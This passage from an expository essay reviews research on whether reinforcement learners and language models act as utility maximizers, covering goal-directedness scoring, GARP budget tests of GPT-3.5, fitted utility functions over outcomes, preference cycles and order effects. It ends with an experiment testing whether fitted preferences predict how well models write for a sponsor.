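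The claim becomes true again if researchers loosen the form enough. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that the result concerns rewards that are Markov relative to one particular set of states. If the state also recorded which button the robot pressed last, the designer could reward it for changing colour, which again redescribes the options. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that a designer who may use several rewards at once can characterize any set of deterministic policies, much as a theorist who posits enough selves can explain any pattern of pairwise choices.

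Abel and colleagues also proved that, for some tasks, a suitable reward exists in each of several environments but no single reward works in all of them. This result supports Stigler and Becker's insistence on keeping the function fixed, because a researcher who chose a new reward for each environment would never notice that no single reward works in all of them.

The Markov restriction limits which sets of policies can all be optimal under the same reward function, but it still allows Shah's construction when the policy depends only on the current state. A robot that twitches in every state can therefore still be a standard reward maximizer. To rule this out, researchers have to stop the utility function from depending directly on the robot's actions.

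### Scoring a system against a stated goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start with a utility function and ask how well it predicts what a system does. For a single decision with *n* options, their score for a policy π is

MEG(π) = max over β of the average of [log π_β(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*)].

- *s* is the situation and *d* is what the system does in it. The average is over what the system actually does.
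- π_β is the behaviour the utility function predicts. It gives each option a probability proportional to exp(β*U*), where *U* is the option's expected utility.
- β says how reliably the system pursues the goal. At 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always takes the best option. The researcher picks the β that predicts best, so a clumsy system can still get credit for trying.
- log(1/*n*) is how well a random guess would have done.

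In their example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or its right, with equal chances, and runs one way or the other. The utility function gives 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the mouse runs towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best β is log 2, about 0.69, because then exp(β) is 2, exp(−β) is ½, and the predicted probability of running towards the cheese is 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The score is

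0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 − log 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

The same formula gives scores for other mice:

| What the mouse does | Score for the cheese goal |
|---|---|
| Always runs towards the cheese | 0.69 |
| Runs towards it 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Runs left or right at random | 0 |
| Always runs left | 0 |
| Always runs away from the cheese | 0.69 |

The mouse that always runs left behaves perfectly regularly, and it maximizes a utility function that rewards running left. But it scores 0 for the cheese, so the claim that it is after the cheese can fail. The last row repeats Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, since the measure allows a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

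They also allow the researcher to search a whole class of utility functions for the one with the highest score, but an experiment on a small grid shows a drawback of doing so. They enlarged the region that counted as the robot's goal, so that more and more policies did well. The score for the stated goal fell, because reaching an easy goal is weak evidence that a robot was aiming at it. The best score in the class stayed high, because it came from a function that rewarded only the squares nearest the robot, which is where the robot went.

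The candidate utility functions must not include functions of the system's own actions. If they do, every deterministic policy gets the top score for goal-directedness, so MacDermott and colleagues think that scoring a language model relative to the text it produces would not be very insightful. They would have to specify what effect the text was supposed to have on the world. A low score doesn't prove that a system has no goal, because the system might be pursuing something nobody thought to measure.

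### Budget choices by GPT-3.5

Early tests of language models fixed less in advance. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Chen, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, the kind of budget choices that economists give to people. In each of 25 decisions, it divided 100 points between two goods at random prices. There were four versions of the test, and the two goods were either risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for itself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. Chen and colleagues ran each version 100 times. They fixed only the goods and the assumption that more is better, without naming a utility function, and this was enough that a violation of GARP would have counted against maximization.

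Between 81 and 95 of each 100 runs had no violations, whereas 99.9% of simulated random choosers had at least one. Then Chen and colleagues changed how they presented the choices. They stated prices as points per unit in place of units per point, or offered 11 baskets from the budget line in place of the whole line. The table gives the average efficiency index:

| | Original wording | Other price wording | Eleven baskets | People, original wording |
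|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 | 0.980 |
| Now or later | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 | 0.985 |
| Self or stranger | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 | 0.967 |
| Meat or tomatoes | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 | 0.963 |

The scores of the 347 Americans who took the same test also fell after the changes, but by less. Part of the fall with eleven baskets may come from the test itself, since a maximizer who cannot choose the points in between may violate GARP. That explanation does not apply to the other price wording, which left every budget unchanged.

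A follower of Stigler and Becker would say that GPT-3.5 had the same tastes throughout and was worse at arithmetic when the wording was unfamiliar. This may be right, and asking the model how much of each good its points would buy could have tested it. The high scores under the original wording are also easier to achieve than they seem, since a program that ignored prices and always put 50 points on each good would score a perfect 1.

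### A utility function for 500 outcomes

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) covered much broader questions. The researchers wrote 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then asked 23 language models which of two states they would prefer, and required them to answer "A" or "B".

They then fitted a utility function in which each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and some random variation σ²(*x*). The probability that a model picks *x* over *y* is

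Φ( [μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ turns the gap between the averages into a probability. If the averages are equal it is 50%, and it approaches 100% as the gap grows.

Mazeika and colleagues did not choose the numbers in advance, so a good fit to the choices used for fitting would mean little. But they held back some choices and checked whether the function predicted them. Poor predictions or frequent cycles would have counted against the claim that one ranking lay behind a model's answers. A model that answered by tossing a coin would produce a cycle among three outcomes a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible records are cycles, as in Ann's case. In the largest models the rate was below 1%, and the function's predictions were better for larger models.

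They also used the fitted function to predict answers to a different kind of question, which is closer to what Stigler and Becker asked for. For example, they asked models which painting they would save from a museum fire, and let them answer freely. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is well short of always, but the function's predictions might have been no better than chance.

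More capable models also had more similar fitted functions. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because the models learned from much the same text. If so, the similarity comes from how companies train models and might disappear if they trained them differently.

### What happens when the order changes

Language models often favour the first option or a particular label, so Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and combined the answers. A model that always answers "A" would then pick each outcome exactly half the time. Averaging would turn this habit into an uninformative preference ordering, in which the model appears indifferent between all 500 outcomes and a constant utility function fits perfectly.

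*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) proposes checking whether a model assigns equal probability to labels A and B when both stand for the same alternative, as it should if it has no bias towards either label. The paper calls this reflexivity. Mongin thought it hard to give reflexivity any empirical meaning. With a human shopper it is hard, but a researcher can read a language model's probabilities for "A" and "B" directly.

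*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reports an earlier finding that whether models seem to have consistent values depends strongly on how researchers elicit them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that the results of revealed-preference tests of language models vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. It recommends using these tests to diagnose a trained system, rather than as evidence that the system has a stable utility function.

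If wording and order caused all of the inconsistency, holding them fixed should remove it. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, held both fixed while testing seven openly available models. They asked about every pair within four sets of 50: which joke was funnier, which person to sacrifice to a runaway car, which American city had more people, and which radioactive isotope had the longer half-life.

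Chawla and colleagues fixed in advance what any single ranking with random noise would imply, though not the ranking itself, provided the noise is of the same kind for every item. If a model picks *x* over *y* at least half the time, and *y* over *z* at least half the time, it should pick *x* over *z* at least as often as it made either of those choices. Every model broke this rule on every subject by more than chance would explain, even when they looked only at answers to one wording in one order. GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

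Not every such violation would refute the function that Mazeika and colleagues fitted. They let the noise differ between outcomes, so choices involving an outcome with very noisy utility can break the rule without forming a cycle. But the three choices by GPT-OSS 20B would refute the function, because it implies that the outcome with the higher average utility is always chosen more than half the time.

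Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several consistent rankings and answers from one of them each time, which is again the theory of several selves. To avoid adding rankings freely, they used a method that favours a small number and tested whether the rankings predicted answers they had held back. Several rankings often predicted better than one. For the runaway car, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The higher figure is less reliable, because in trials on artificial data the method worked well with up to four rankings and less well with five.

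But the questions about cities and isotopes have right answers, and a model whose rankings of three cities by population form a circle has made a mistake about population, whatever its tastes. So a follower of Stigler and Becker could blame some of the cycles about jokes and sacrifices on limited ability too. The models were also fairly small, with 7 to 35 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Mazeika and colleagues found the fewest cycles in the largest models, so the two results may not conflict.

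### Fixing the form of the function

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) fixed more in advance. They gave six models a description of a person's preferences and asked what that person would pay for particular flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They let each item have any value, but assumed that an offer is worth the item's value minus its price. They also chose the questions before seeing any answers.

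This form links the answers to two kinds of question. Suppose a model's answers put the most the person would pay at $300 for flight A and $200 for flight B. If A costs $250 and B costs $180, the offers are worth $50 and $20 to the person, net of price. So when Ford and colleagues ask how B's price would have to change to make the person indifferent, the model's answer should be a fall of $30. If its answers average a fall of $80, no set of values for the flights fits all its answers.

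They repeated each question and compared averages, so that random variation would not count as inconsistency. They still found large and persistent disagreements, particularly between the two ways of asking. A single utility function of this form therefore cannot summarize the answers. The form may be wrong for some people, since $100 matters more to someone who has already spent most of her money on rent. The result is a serious problem for software that shops on a person's behalf by asking a language model for her values. But because the models were judging what somebody else would want, it is not evidence about what they themselves maximize, if anything.

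### Choices with consequences

In most of these experiments, a model's choice had no consequences, but in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models chose between shorter and longer versions of a task, between questions to answer, and between pieces of professional work. Wang and colleagues fitted scores to the choices afterwards, so they did not test a function fixed in advance, but frequent cycles would have counted against a single ranking. More capable models had fewer cycles, as in the earlier study. Several models had large position biases, which Wang and colleagues removed statistically from the scores.

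They also gave models free time to write whatever they liked, then had a language model compose questions that would call for similar writing. Nearly all the models chose these over nearly every kind of question that people had written. Here behaviour in one situation predicted choices in another, as a fixed utility function should allow. But the models also preferred well-written questions, so the language model's style may explain part of the result.

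When two models' scores were used to rank kinds of question, the rankings typically had a correlation of about 0.79, where 1 would mean the same order. For professional work the correlation was 0.5 to 0.6, and a few pairs of models hardly agreed. So whether one model's ranking is a fair guide to another's depends on the choices being ranked.

### Carrying a fitted function into new work

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, came closest to following Stigler and Becker's rule. They fitted utility functions to seven models' choices among outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from various countries or adopting various policies. The functions predicted 94.4% of the choices they had held back. Zhou and Ackerman then kept each function fixed and used it to predict something quite different, how well the model would write.

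They asked each model for essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. They told the model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work was judged the best in a competition. The model ranked this outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Other language models compared the two pieces without knowing which was which. If the fitted function governed the model's behaviour, the piece written for the preferred outcome should usually have won.

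| What differed between the two prompts | Piece expected to be better | How often it won |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own ranking of the funded outcome | Written for the higher-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| A plea to do well because the competition mattered | Written after the plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | Written as a "world-class" writer | 61.2% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from an even split, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect. The plea, by contrast, had a clear effect in 25 of them.

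A defender of maximization can still follow Popper's advice and look for the error in the description of the situation. The models could evidently write better than they usually did, so inability does not explain the result, but perhaps they did not believe the story about the sponsor. They did not simply ignore the consequences in the prompt, since they wrote worse when success would fund something harmful, winning only 40.5% of comparisons with pieces written for no cause. But their training may have discouraged helping with anything harmful, whether or not they believed the story. The defender could also say that effort lowers a model's utility by more than the outcomes would have raised it. A researcher could test for disbelief by giving models a sponsor whose payments they can verify, and for the effect of effort by varying how much work the task requires.

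A utility function may also predict behavior better in situations similar to the one it was estimated from. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) used models' decisions under uncertainty to infer how they traded off different kinds of outcome within a particular task. These trade-offs described the models' later actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did. Similarly, an estimate of a shopper's demand for coffee might predict her coffee purchases next month but not how hard she works.
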